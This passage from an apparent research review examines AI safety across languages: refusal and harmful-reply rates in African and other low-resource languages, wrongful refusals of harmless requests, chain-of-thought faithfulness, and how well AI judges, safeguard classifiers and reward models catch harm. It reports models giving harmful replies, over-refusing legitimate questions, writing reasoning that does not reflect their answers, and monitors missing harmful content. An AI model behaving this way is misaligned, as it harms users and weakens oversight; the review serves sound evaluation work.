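| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2 → 63.4 | 9.4 → 10.8 | 7.3 → 25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 → 53.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 78.1 → 62.7 | 15.8 → 17.2 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

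On average, refusals were about 15 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English, but harmful replies were only 1.4 points higher. Off-target replies made up the rest of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 refused at almost the same rate in the African languages as in English, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many harmful replies in the African languages. Developers have since released stronger models than any in this table.

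Akinode and colleagues interpret off-target replies mainly as failures to understand the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro surely understands English but gave off-target replies to 22% of English prompts. The labels are also uncertain, because the grader agreed with native speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

The kind of harm mattered too. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 2% of the translated prompts in English and 1% in Swahili, compared with 20% and 12% of the prompts written about African settings. The African prompts were harder than average because the researchers had removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, but the higher rate in English shows that language alone does not explain the harmful replies.

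Even recent open models of similar size can differ in how much their refusals vary by language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models in seven languages and let them call a tool before answering. When it called no tool, Gemma 4 31B gave harmful answers to between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful answers in any of the languages when it called no tool, but it gave some after calling one.

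### Training models to refuse in more languages

Developers could also train refusal directly in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared ways of doing this in 12 European languages. They trained two Llama models that no longer refused reliably on pairs of replies to harmful requests, rewarding the refusal over the harmful answer in each pair. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after training. "Lower" means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and "higher" means the other six languages, including English.

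| Training languages | 8B, higher | 8B, lower | 70B, higher | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The results for the 70B model support this. Its rate of harmful replies in Slovenian was 20% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. In the 8B model, however, English-only training led to fewer harmful replies in the lower-resource group than training in all 12 languages.

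After English-only training, however, the 8B model replied in the user's own language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe in the table, but the user may not understand why the system won't help.

None of these languages is as poorly resourced as Swahili, and Aziz and colleagues put Polish in their high-resource group. Miao and colleagues included Swahili. They trained less than 1% of each model's parameters, chosen from the connections they had linked to refusal. On the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the training cut Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful replies from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili and from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali.

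### Wrongful refusals

A nurse might ask in Swahili how much of a syrup would poison a small child, because a mother has found the bottle empty. A model that reacts to the word "poison" may refuse when the nurse urgently needs an answer. Training that rewards only refusals could make such mistaken refusals more common, and a test that contains only harmful requests would not reveal them.

Aziz and colleagues found by far the highest rate of wrongful refusals in Yoruba. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba and 43.5% of harmful ones, so whether it refused had almost nothing to do with whether the request was harmful. Gemma refused 30.4% of harmless requests. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions translated from English, so local customs or politics are unlikely to explain the refusals. Akinode and colleagues point out that refusing a harmless request can be a sign that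 the model did not understand it.

The size of the problem is uncertain because graders differ in what they count as a refusal. When Aziz and colleagues replaced their grader with another AI model, Qwen's measured refusal rate in four low-resource languages barely changed for harmful requests but rose by 12 points for harmless ones.

Models may be especially likely to refuse questions about local history and customs. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that safety rules built around English speakers' concerns lead models to refuse legitimate local questions. Their main example is a student who asks in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets a full answer. They attribute this behaviour to GPT-5, but the paper they cite for it dates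 from 2024, before that model existed. The example also doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

Wrongful refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate the 315 supposedly harmful prompts in their main test, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model would have scored well on it by refusing to answer.

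### What this means for a critic

An AI critic might have to warn a judge that an answer in Swahili is harmful. The closest test of this ability used safeguard models, which label requests and replies as safe or harmful but do not write critiques. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested 20 of these models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored each model by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is high when a model catches most harmful items with few false alarms. On replies about general topics, scores averaged 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Burmese and Tamil were the hardest.

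Scores were about 21 points lower on replies about local taboos than on general ones, even in English. Part of that gap may exist because the two sets have different proportions of harmful items, which affects this measure. Still, the gap suggests that translating everything into English would not give a critic the local knowledge it lacks.

Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the stronger safeguard models, misclassified more than 99% of the pairs in which an innocent request received a harmful reply, often labeling both as safe. The nurse's questions are nearly always innocent, so a critic with the same weakness could miss a dangerous answer.

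The rest is inference from the studies of refusal. If a model detects harm in a Swahili request but doesn't refuse, it might do better as a critic, because a direct question about whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on its tendency to refuse. If it fails to detect the harm, a second copy acting as critic will probably miss it too. A critic whose alarm threshold was set in English may also raise too few alarms in Swahili. A few dozen labelled Swahili examples might correct that, as they did for the classifier, but a threshold set too low would produce false alarms, and a nurse who sees many of them may stop reading the warnings.

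## How reasoning changes with the language

An AI system that writes out its reasoning gives the nurse more to check than one that only answers "three times a day", but the reasoning can still mislead her. It may end in a wrong answer, or reach the right answer by steps that the system would not have shown an English speaker. It may also have had little influence on the answer, in which case checking it tells her little. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

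*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy, consistency and faithfulness in eight open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained on reasoning that the full model generated. The questions came from a general-knowledge exam in 15 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and from a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, including Swahili.

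### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

These models tend to reason in English whatever the language of the question. Zhao and colleagues tried to change that in two ways. They either told the model in the prompt to think in the language of the question, or wrote the opening words of its reasoning in that language ("By request, I will begin to think in…") and let it continue. The table shows exam accuracy in percent, with the share of the reasoning that was in the requested language in brackets. Guessing would score 25%.

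| Model | English, instruction | Swahili, instruction | Swahili, opening words | Yoruba, instruction | Yoruba, opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 84 (95) | 63 (6) | 62 (90) | 40 (9) | 36 (94) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 78 (96) | 38 (40) | 35 (94) | 28 (20) | 25 (94) |
| Qwen3 14B | 77 (96) | 48 (2) | 24 (96) | 42 (7) | 20 (91) |

The instruction mostly failed. The opening words worked, but they halved Qwen3's accuracy in Swahili, to the level of guessing, while the 70B model lost only one point. The 70B model already scored 21 points lower in Swahili than in English when hardly any of its reasoning was in Swahili, so much of its difficulty must lie in understanding the question or recalling the facts.

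The effect on accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a 32B distilled model in 11 languages. On competition maths, the share of reasoning in the requested language rose from 46% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 70% to 72%.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, attribute the difference to the long chains of steps that hard problems need. They compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, for questions in nine languages. On competition maths, switching from English to the question's language reduced a 32B distilled model's accuracy by 28.8% on average. In Swahili, Telugu and Marathi, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. The kinds of mistakes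 also changed. Failures to produce a usable output, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% of a 70B model's errors when it reasoned in English to 11.3% when it did not. A nurse would notice endless repetition, but she is less likely to notice a misapplied concept. In Telugu, the share of errors that were misapplied concepts doubled from 14% to 28%.

### Training that reduces the cost

Training a model on a small amount of reasoning in the target language can help considerably. Barua and colleagues machine-translated 1,000 English chains of thought into each language they studied and trained a separate copy of an 8B Qwen3 model on each translated set. The Telugu copy scored 34.0% on a general exam in Telugu, compared with 15.5% for a copy trained on 20,000 English chains. In French, training on the larger English set worked slightly better.

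Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse if it rewards only right answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such a reward drove language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for using the right language restored it without lowering accuracy. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on nine models of up to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned a reward, which was 50% larger if the model reasoned in the chosen language, either English or the language of the question. After 500 training steps, the models that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average than those that reasoned in the language of the question.

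The lead was substantially larger in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The averages also leave out the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues trained a model to reason in a language only if it already did so at least 2.5% of the time, since a model cannot learn from a reward it never receives.

Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, trained a 14B model specifically for Swahili maths, with the reward

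format × (0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × correctness).

The format score is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise, so a malformed output earns nothing. The similarity score measures how many short runs of characters and words the reasoning shares with a reference solution in Swahili. The model solved 79.2% of a set of grade-school problems. GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, scored 68.0% under the same strict marking, partly because it put stray characters around its answers. It scored 78.8% in an earlier study that chose the best prompt for each model.

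Two Swahili-speaking researchers on the project compared the solutions without knowing which model had written them, and preferred GPT-4o's overall. The similarity reward checks wording, so a fluent Swahili solution with an invalid step can still score well.

An AI judge can give feedback on the steps themselves, but it may read Swahili badly. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained in Translation*, presented at ACL 2026, get around this by showing the judge an English solution that the model in training never sees. They call the method self-play with privileged pairwise feedback, and it works as follows:

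1. The researchers train a 7B Qwen 2.5 model on English solutions translated into 18 languages.
2. The model writes eight responses to each new question.
3. The judge, GPT-4o mini, compares every pair and picks the response closer to the English solution. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.
4. Each response earns the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, plus a point each for a right answer, the required format and at least 70% of the text in the right language.

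The self-play consists of comparing the model's responses with each other. Rewarding each response by its share of wins also works when the judge's preferences are inconsistent. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three responses can't be ranked consistently, but each has won half its comparisons and earns the same reward.

The trained model averaged 61.9% on four tests, compared with 55.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained on about eight times as many examples. Without the judge, the method reached 57.8%. The English solution seems to contribute little of this gain. In a separate comparison, the model scored 64.6% when trained with a judge that saw the solution and 63.5% when trained with one that did not.

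Sutawika and colleagues also tested the judge directly. They took responses with right and wrong answers, swapped some of the final answers, and recorded how often the judge preferred the reasoning that had originally led to a right answer.

| Final answers shown to the judge | With English solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the good reasoning, wrong with the bad | 86% | 76% |
| Right in both responses | 77% | 81% |
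| Wrong in both responses | 60% | 47% |

The English solution helped most when both answers were wrong, though 60% accuracy is still not far above chance. It hurt slightly when both were right, perhaps because a matching final answer drew the judge's attention away from the steps. This is a problem for oversight because checking the answer alone will miss bad reasoning behind a right answer.

### The same answer by different steps

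To compare reasoning across languages, Zhao and colleagues took the reasoning a 14B distilled model had written for a maths problem in one language, inserted it under the same problem in another, and asked for the answer. Accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese reasoning, while accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu reasoning. Swahili reasoning led to the right answer 26% of the time under a Swahili question and only 33% under an English one, so most of the weakness was in the reasoning.

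This experiment shows that reasoning differs in quality, but two correct chains of thought can also differ in content. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of chains of thought that both led to the right answer. They tested six models, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages, none of them low-resource.

For each step in one text, their software finds the most similar step in the other. The scale runs from 0, typical of unrelated sentences, to 1, typical of a translation. If a is the average best match for the steps of the first text and b the average for the second, the similarity of the two texts is

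S = 2ab ÷ (a + b).

Suppose the steps of an English text closely match steps in a Spanish one (a = 0.8), but the Spanish text has extra steps that match nothing in the English (b = 0.5). Then S is 0.62. Averages in the study ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the test.

Those levels depend on the software, so a comparison within English is more informative. Sun and colleagues reworded questions in English and had two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, answer both versions. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English texts resembled each other more than the English text resembled its counterparts in other languages. In a small study of Claude's reasoning, bilingual readers rated whether the reasoning in two texts was alike, and their ratings also tracked S. The readers attributed the differences more to missing content, level of detail and order than to wording.

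A model can reason differently in two languages and still be right in both, but the difference can be a warning sign. Among the English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs whose answers agreed, about 2% agreed on a wrong answer. The quarter of pairs with the least similar reasoning contained 44% of these shared errors. Comparing the reasoning could therefore catch some cases in which a nurse asks in two languages and gets the same wrong dose twice. Flagging every pair in that quarter would mostly produce false alarms, however, because only about 3 or 4 in 100 of them were wrong.

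### Whether the reasoning determines the answer

A common test of faithfulness is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Zhao and colleagues changed one number in the last sentence of the reasoning on maths problems. The 32B distilled model adopted the wrong number 12% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, and the 70B model did so 24% and 53% of the time. But the 7B model adopted it slightly more often in English, and Qwen3 14B seldom did in either language.

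The drop in accuracy is a less reliable measure. The 7B model lost only 3 points in Swahili after the change, but that was more than half of its original accuracy.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for such differences. A model relies on its written reasoning mainly when it can't recall the answer. Models know less in low-resource languages, so they should rely on their reasoning more often there when answering knowledge questions. The language should matter less in maths or logic, where the model has to work out the answer in any language.

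They tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in eight languages, from English to Swahili and Yoruba. The 1,347 exam questions came from four knowledge subjects, including clinical knowledge and world religions, and four reasoning subjects, including formal logic and algebra. Once a model had answered, the researchers altered its reasoning in one of four ways:

- They kept only the first third.
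- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had a larger model replace one word with its opposite.
- They had the larger model paraphrase the first three quarters, and let the original model finish.

They then measured how probable the original answer was with the altered reasoning in place. If the probability was z before and z′ after, reliance is log z − log z′. A fall from 0.99 to 0.50 gives 0.68, and no change gives 0. To relate this to language, they fitted

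average reliance = model effect + subject effect + β × R,

where R is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of text in the language in a large web collection. R is 12.5 for English, 7.5 for Swahili and 4.6 for Yoruba.

With one word reversed, reliance was 0.16 higher on knowledge questions for each tenfold drop in available text (β = −0.16) and almost unchanged on reasoning questions (β = 0.01). The reversal changed the probability of the answer on 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba, though the answer itself usually stayed the same. In world religions, where the effect was steepest, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

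Dots and paraphrases also had more effect on knowledge questions in low-resource languages. Keeping only the first third of the reasoning had no clear effect there, and on reasoning questions it had more effect in high-resource languages.

The models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on their reasoning. Within any one language, though, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for others. On this evidence, an oversight tool could not use low confidence in a particular Swahili answer as a sign that the answer depends on the model's reasoning.

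Resck and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning may be most informative in the languages where researchers have checked it least. The evidence for this is thin in places. Only 35% of Yoruba attempts produced both usable reasoning and a usable answer, compared with 97% in English. On these four-option questions, only 31% of the usable Yoruba answers were correct. The trend also depends heavily on Swahili and Yoruba, which account for most of the range in R. The larger model sometimes rewrote much of a Swahili text when it should have changed one word. When the researchers kept only the clean edits, the trend on knowledge questions remained, but its difference from the trend on reasoning questions shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant.

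Zhao and colleagues' results support the idea that models rely more on their written reasoning outside English, but they come from maths, where the hypothesis predicts little effect. Perhaps a 32B model can solve a grade-school problem in English without writing the steps, and so ignores a wrong number in them, but needs the steps in Swahili. If so, the strongest models of late 2026 should rely less on their Swahili reasoning than these small models do, because they know more in Swahili, but none of these intervention studies tested them.

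In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite. They translated reasoning from six open models into English, removed the final answer, and asked another AI model which option the reasoning supported. For Qwen3 32B, the reasoning failed to support the model's own answer in 2.2% of cases in English and 9.8% in Korean. Across the six models, such failures were at least about twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. The amount of text in a language does not explain this well, since Qwen3 32B's failure rate was only 2.3% in Ukrainian, which the study classes as lower-resource. Some of the failures may also come from the translation or from the AI evaluator, which matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 test cases.

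The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Ovalle and colleagues measured whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning, while Resck and colleagues measured whether the answer changes when the reasoning does. A model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when that reasoning is poor, and human assessors in *PluraMath* (2026) found reasoning less coherent in underrepresented languages, with frequent switches into English. The answer can also depend on influences that the reasoning leaves out. Resck and colleagues cite an experiment in which models almost never mentioned misleading hints that the researchers had planted in the prompt.

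### The judge's dilemma

Suppose the leaflet allows the child 300 mg a day and a spoonful of the syrup holds 150 mg. The nurse reads English well enough to understand the numbers on a leaflet but not to follow a page of argument. When the model reasons in English, it correctly calculates a dose of one spoonful twice a day, but it assumes that the child is taking no other medicine with the same ingredient. The nurse knows that the mother has also bought cold drops, but she misses the assumption. When the model reasons in Swahili, it takes a spoonful to be 100 mg and calculates a dose of one spoonful three times a day. The nurse sees "100 mg", checks the bottle and catches the mistake.

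Whether she is better off with the Swahili reasoning depends on how many mistakes she can catch. Let E be the share of answers that are right when the model reasons in English, and S the share when it reasons in Swahili. If she cannot check the English reasoning at all, she ends up with E. If she corrects a share c of the wrong Swahili answers, she ends up with S + c(1 − S), which is better when

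c > (E − S) ÷ (1 − S).

For one 8B model that Barua and colleagues tested on maths, E was 71% and S was 21%, so a judge would have to correct 64% of the wrong answers to break even. If training raised S to 67%, she would have to correct only 12%. In both cases, she would have to correct more if she also rejected some right answers.

The model could also reason in English and then write an explanation in Swahili. She could read the explanation, but it would come after the answer and might leave out the assumption about other medicines. Swahili reasoning written before the answer may have an advantage, because if the reliance hypothesis holds for her model, correcting "100 mg" to "150 mg" and asking it to continue from there is more likely to change the dose.

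## AI judges in low-resource languages

Most debate experiments use an AI model as the judge instead of a person because it is cheaper and can read thousands of debates. AI judges also help train other models. A reward model scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge reads Swahili badly, an experiment may be misleading about how much debate would help the nurse. Training may also reward wrong Swahili answers, which she would have to catch herself.

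An AI judge may accept or reject an answer, grade it, or pick the better of two. Researchers can compare its verdicts with human judgements, or they can give it the same answer in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. The second check doesn't need annotators who speak the low-resource language, but it misses mistakes that the judge makes in every language.

### Agreement beyond chance

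Suppose an AI judge and a Swahili-speaking pharmacist label the same 100 answers. Each finds 80 of them acceptable, and their labels match on 80 answers. That sounds respectable, but two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "acceptable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "unacceptable" 4% of the time. They would agree on 68% of the answers by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

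kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. In multilingual studies, each language can count as a rater, so the same model judging in Thai and in Swahili counts as two raters.

The 80% agreement also hides something that matters to the nurse. The pharmacist rejects 20 answers, and the judge accepts 10 of those.

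Kappa is harder to interpret when nearly all the answers are good. If both raters accept 97% of answers, they will agree on 94% by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.14.

### The same answer in several languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge parallel texts from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. Every answer was the correct one from the dataset, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them. The table shows two of the tasks, reading comprehension in 11 languages and grade-school maths in ten, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. "Match" is the average percentage of verdicts that are the same in two languages, and can be calculated from the other two figures.

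| Judge | Reading: accepted (%) | Reading: kappa | Reading: match (%) | Maths: accepted (%) | Maths: kappa | Maths: match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.37 | 91 | 85 | 0.24 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 0.14 | 96 | 75 | 0.19 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93 | 0.36 | 92 | 76 | 0.26 | 73 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 97 | 0.30 | 96 | 56 | 0.19 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 0.07 | 69 | 64 | 0.10 | 59 |

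On reading comprehension, GPT-3.5 gave matching verdicts more often than GPT-4o, but its kappa was less than half as high, mostly because it accepted nearly everything. The inconsistency in maths is harder to attribute to one-sided verdicts, because Aya rejected 44% of the correct solutions and its verdicts in two languages matched only 60% of the time.

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the 50 values they list average 0.21. Judges were more consistent when they answered yes or no (0.24) than when they graded from 1 to 5 (0.17).

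Verdicts in low-resource languages agreed especially poorly with those in English. On reading comprehension, the kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths, Llama's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, no better than chance.

Neither size nor multilingual training reliably made judges more consistent. Among Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, consistency did not rise steadily with size, and on translation the 14B model was more consistent than the 72B one. Aya was trained specifically for multilingual use but had no clear advantage over the other judges. Fu and Liu suspect that its results on maths were poor because it is weak at maths, and a judge that cannot solve a problem will struggle to mark the solution.

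A majority vote of the three open models was usually more consistent than the worst of them, which helps someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. But on yes/no verdicts, the vote beat the best of the three on only two of the five tasks.

Fu and Liu's study contains no wrong answers, so a judge that said "correct" every time would have scored 100%. This is a large limitation for oversight, because the study didn't test whether a judge would accept a wrong dose, which is what the nurse most needs to know.

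### Agreement with human scores

*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) included answers of varying quality. Ten AI judges graded 500 texts in each of seven languages, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these grades and human scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no relationship. The researchers classify Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu as low-resource.

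All ten judges did best in English, French or German, and nine did worst in Telugu. Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.67 in Telugu, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Each text had the same reference score in every language, so translation errors may account for some of the drop.

Here, the larger Qwen and Llama models followed human scores more closely than the smaller ones in every language, although the difference for Llama in Telugu was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Fu and Liu, who measured whether verdicts stayed the same across languages. A larger judge can be better at telling good answers from bad ones in Telugu and still grade the same answer differently in English.

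Surprisingly, showing the judge a reference answer usually made its judgments worse. Gemini's correlation fell by 0.20 in Telugu but hardly changed in English. Qwen 2.5 72B was an exception and improved slightly in almost every language. Experimenters who give a judge a reference answer should therefore check that it helps in the language being tested.

Chang and colleagues also made deliberate changes to titles and summaries. They swapped one name or thing for another, turned positive statements into negative ones, added unsupported material, or made the wording needlessly difficult. They then measured how many points each change cost:

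sensitivity = average grade before the change − average grade after it

Suppose a judge grades "give twice a day" 5 and "do not give twice a day" 2 in English, but grades the Telugu translations 5 and 4. Its sensitivity, the difference between the two grades, is 3 in English and 1 in Telugu, so it is much more likely to miss the reversed meaning in Telugu.

Most judges were most sensitive in English, and most also followed human scores best in English. GPT-3.5, however, was most sensitive in Urdu when grading titles. GPT-4o translated the texts into the four low-resource languages and wrote the altered versions, which people then reviewed.

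### The language of the instructions

An experimenter also has to decide how to instruct the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of which it classes as low-resource. Some strategies asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave sample grades, and others changed the language of the instructions. The judges gave more than a million grades from 1 to 5, mostly to human-written reference answers.

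The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in grades, and the choice of strategy only 1.2%. But the combination of the two explained another 5.6%, because a strategy that raised one judge's grades could lower another's.

The clearest example is writing the instructions in the answer's language instead of in English. The table shows how this changed the average grade.

| Judge | Swahili | Yoruba | Average over 19 languages |
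|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.33 | +0.76 | +0.83 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −1.20 | −2.16 | −0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.49 | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

The average effect across the four judges is just +0.05, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the language of the instructions hardly matters.

Part of Gemma's gain came from its unusually low grades with the basic English prompt. Aya's losses are also uncertain. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor instructions may have caused Aya's loss in Yoruba.

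Human ratings of about 12,600 machine translations in African languages provide a better test of which instructions work. With instructions in the language of the translation, the correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for Gemma's grades and only 0.22 for Aya's. With English instructions that gave the judge the role of a professional translator, it was 0.42 for Gemma and 0.40 for Aya. An experimenter who chose instructions in the language of the translation because they suited Gemma would therefore get a much worse judge by switching to Aya.

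### Ten languages, two models and one AI judge

Government AI institutes ran a test closer to safety work, in which an AI judge and human annotators labelled the same replies. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the exercise, which Singapore led with institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It went as follows:

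1. The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They translated all or some of them into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.
2. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B.
3. A third model, which the report does not name, labelled each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and as a refusal or not.
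4. Human annotators labelled the same replies, and their label counted when the two differed.

Overall, non-English replies were acceptable slightly less often than English ones, which fits the refusal gap in other studies. The table shows how often the AI and human labels differed.

| Language | Japanese | Telugu | Mandarin | Farsi | French | Korean | Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
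| Labels that differed (%) | 18.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5 or less |

A language's resource level alone does not predict how often the AI judge differed from the human annotators. The judge differed from them more often in Japanese and French than in Kiswahili (Swahili), even though Japanese and French have far more digital text.

The percentages are hard to interpret, however, because they seem to combine the two kinds of label. In French, the AI judge and the annotators agreed in 97% of cases on whether a reply was acceptable, but disagreed more often on whether it was a refusal. A reply that warns the user and suggests a legal alternative may be safe whether or not it counts as a refusal.

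The Japanese institute published counts that separate the labels for 400 prompts. The last two rows follow from the counts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that annotators found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies that the AI judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies that the AI judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

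For the second model, the AI judge agreed with the annotators on 95% of replies but accepted 19 of the 30 bad ones. The Japanese institute considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected an acceptable reply, but a screen that misses about half of the harmful replies would need a lot of human backup.

Even these counts may make the judge look better than it is, because the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked and some may have deferred to them. The institute recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

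### Warnings followed by harmful content

The AI judge and the annotator disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The reply explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

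A high rate of disagreement "in Telugu" or "in Japanese" doesn't necessarily mean that the AI judge reads those languages badly, because many of the replies it judged were in English. One of the two tested models replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and 62% of the output in one of the Japanese tests was in English. The judge could make mistakes on English replies as well. When a Telugu prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with an unauthorized deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, one model replied in English with a step-by-step procedure and a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the reply because it discussed ethics.

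Other mistakes did depend on the language. In Farsi, a refusal often comes after an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that weren't at the beginning of the reply. It also labelled a Swahili reply as not a refusal, although the reply began "Samahani, siwezi…" ("Sorry, I can't…"). When a user asked in Farsi about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the reply suggested talking to the neighbour directly, while the English reply had advised keeping away and telling the authorities. The judge accepted the Farsi reply, although its advice could have put the user in danger.

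The low rate of disagreement in Swahili is encouraging, but it may be partly due to bad replies. Some Swahili replies repeated the prompt or answered a different question. The Telugu annotator pointed out that many replies counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the request. An AI judge and a person can easily agree that such a reply is harmless, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the judge would handle a fluent and dangerous one.

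Each language's results come from a single run, although trial runs in English and Japanese had given fairly consistent results. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw a reply again. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreaking prompts, the type that caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them. The order of languages in the table is only a rough guide because the tests differed in so many ways.

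### Reward models

A reward model usually scores an answer without explaining the score. To test one, researchers can show it a better and a worse answer and record how often it scores the better one higher. Guessing would be right half the time. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested five open reward models and seven AI judges this way on 4,981 pairs of answers in 18 languages.

The reward models chose the better answer in 65% to 76% of pairs overall, but their results varied widely by subject. In the safety pairs, the better answer was a refusal and the worse one was harmful. The best reward model, Skywork, got 82% of these right. FsfairX got only 14% right, which means it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Training on FsfairX's scores could teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

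Averaged over all 12 systems, accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 18.4% on the safety pairs and by 12.8% on questions about rhymes, spelling and similar features of language. Son and colleagues define low-resource languages by the same cutoff as Aziz and colleagues, a 0.1% share of Common Crawl.

Judges were more accurate on maths in low-resource languages, probably because the model that wrote the solutions made cruder mistakes in those languages that were easier to spot. A judge that does well on Swahili maths today might therefore do worse once models learn to write convincing wrong solutions in Swahili.

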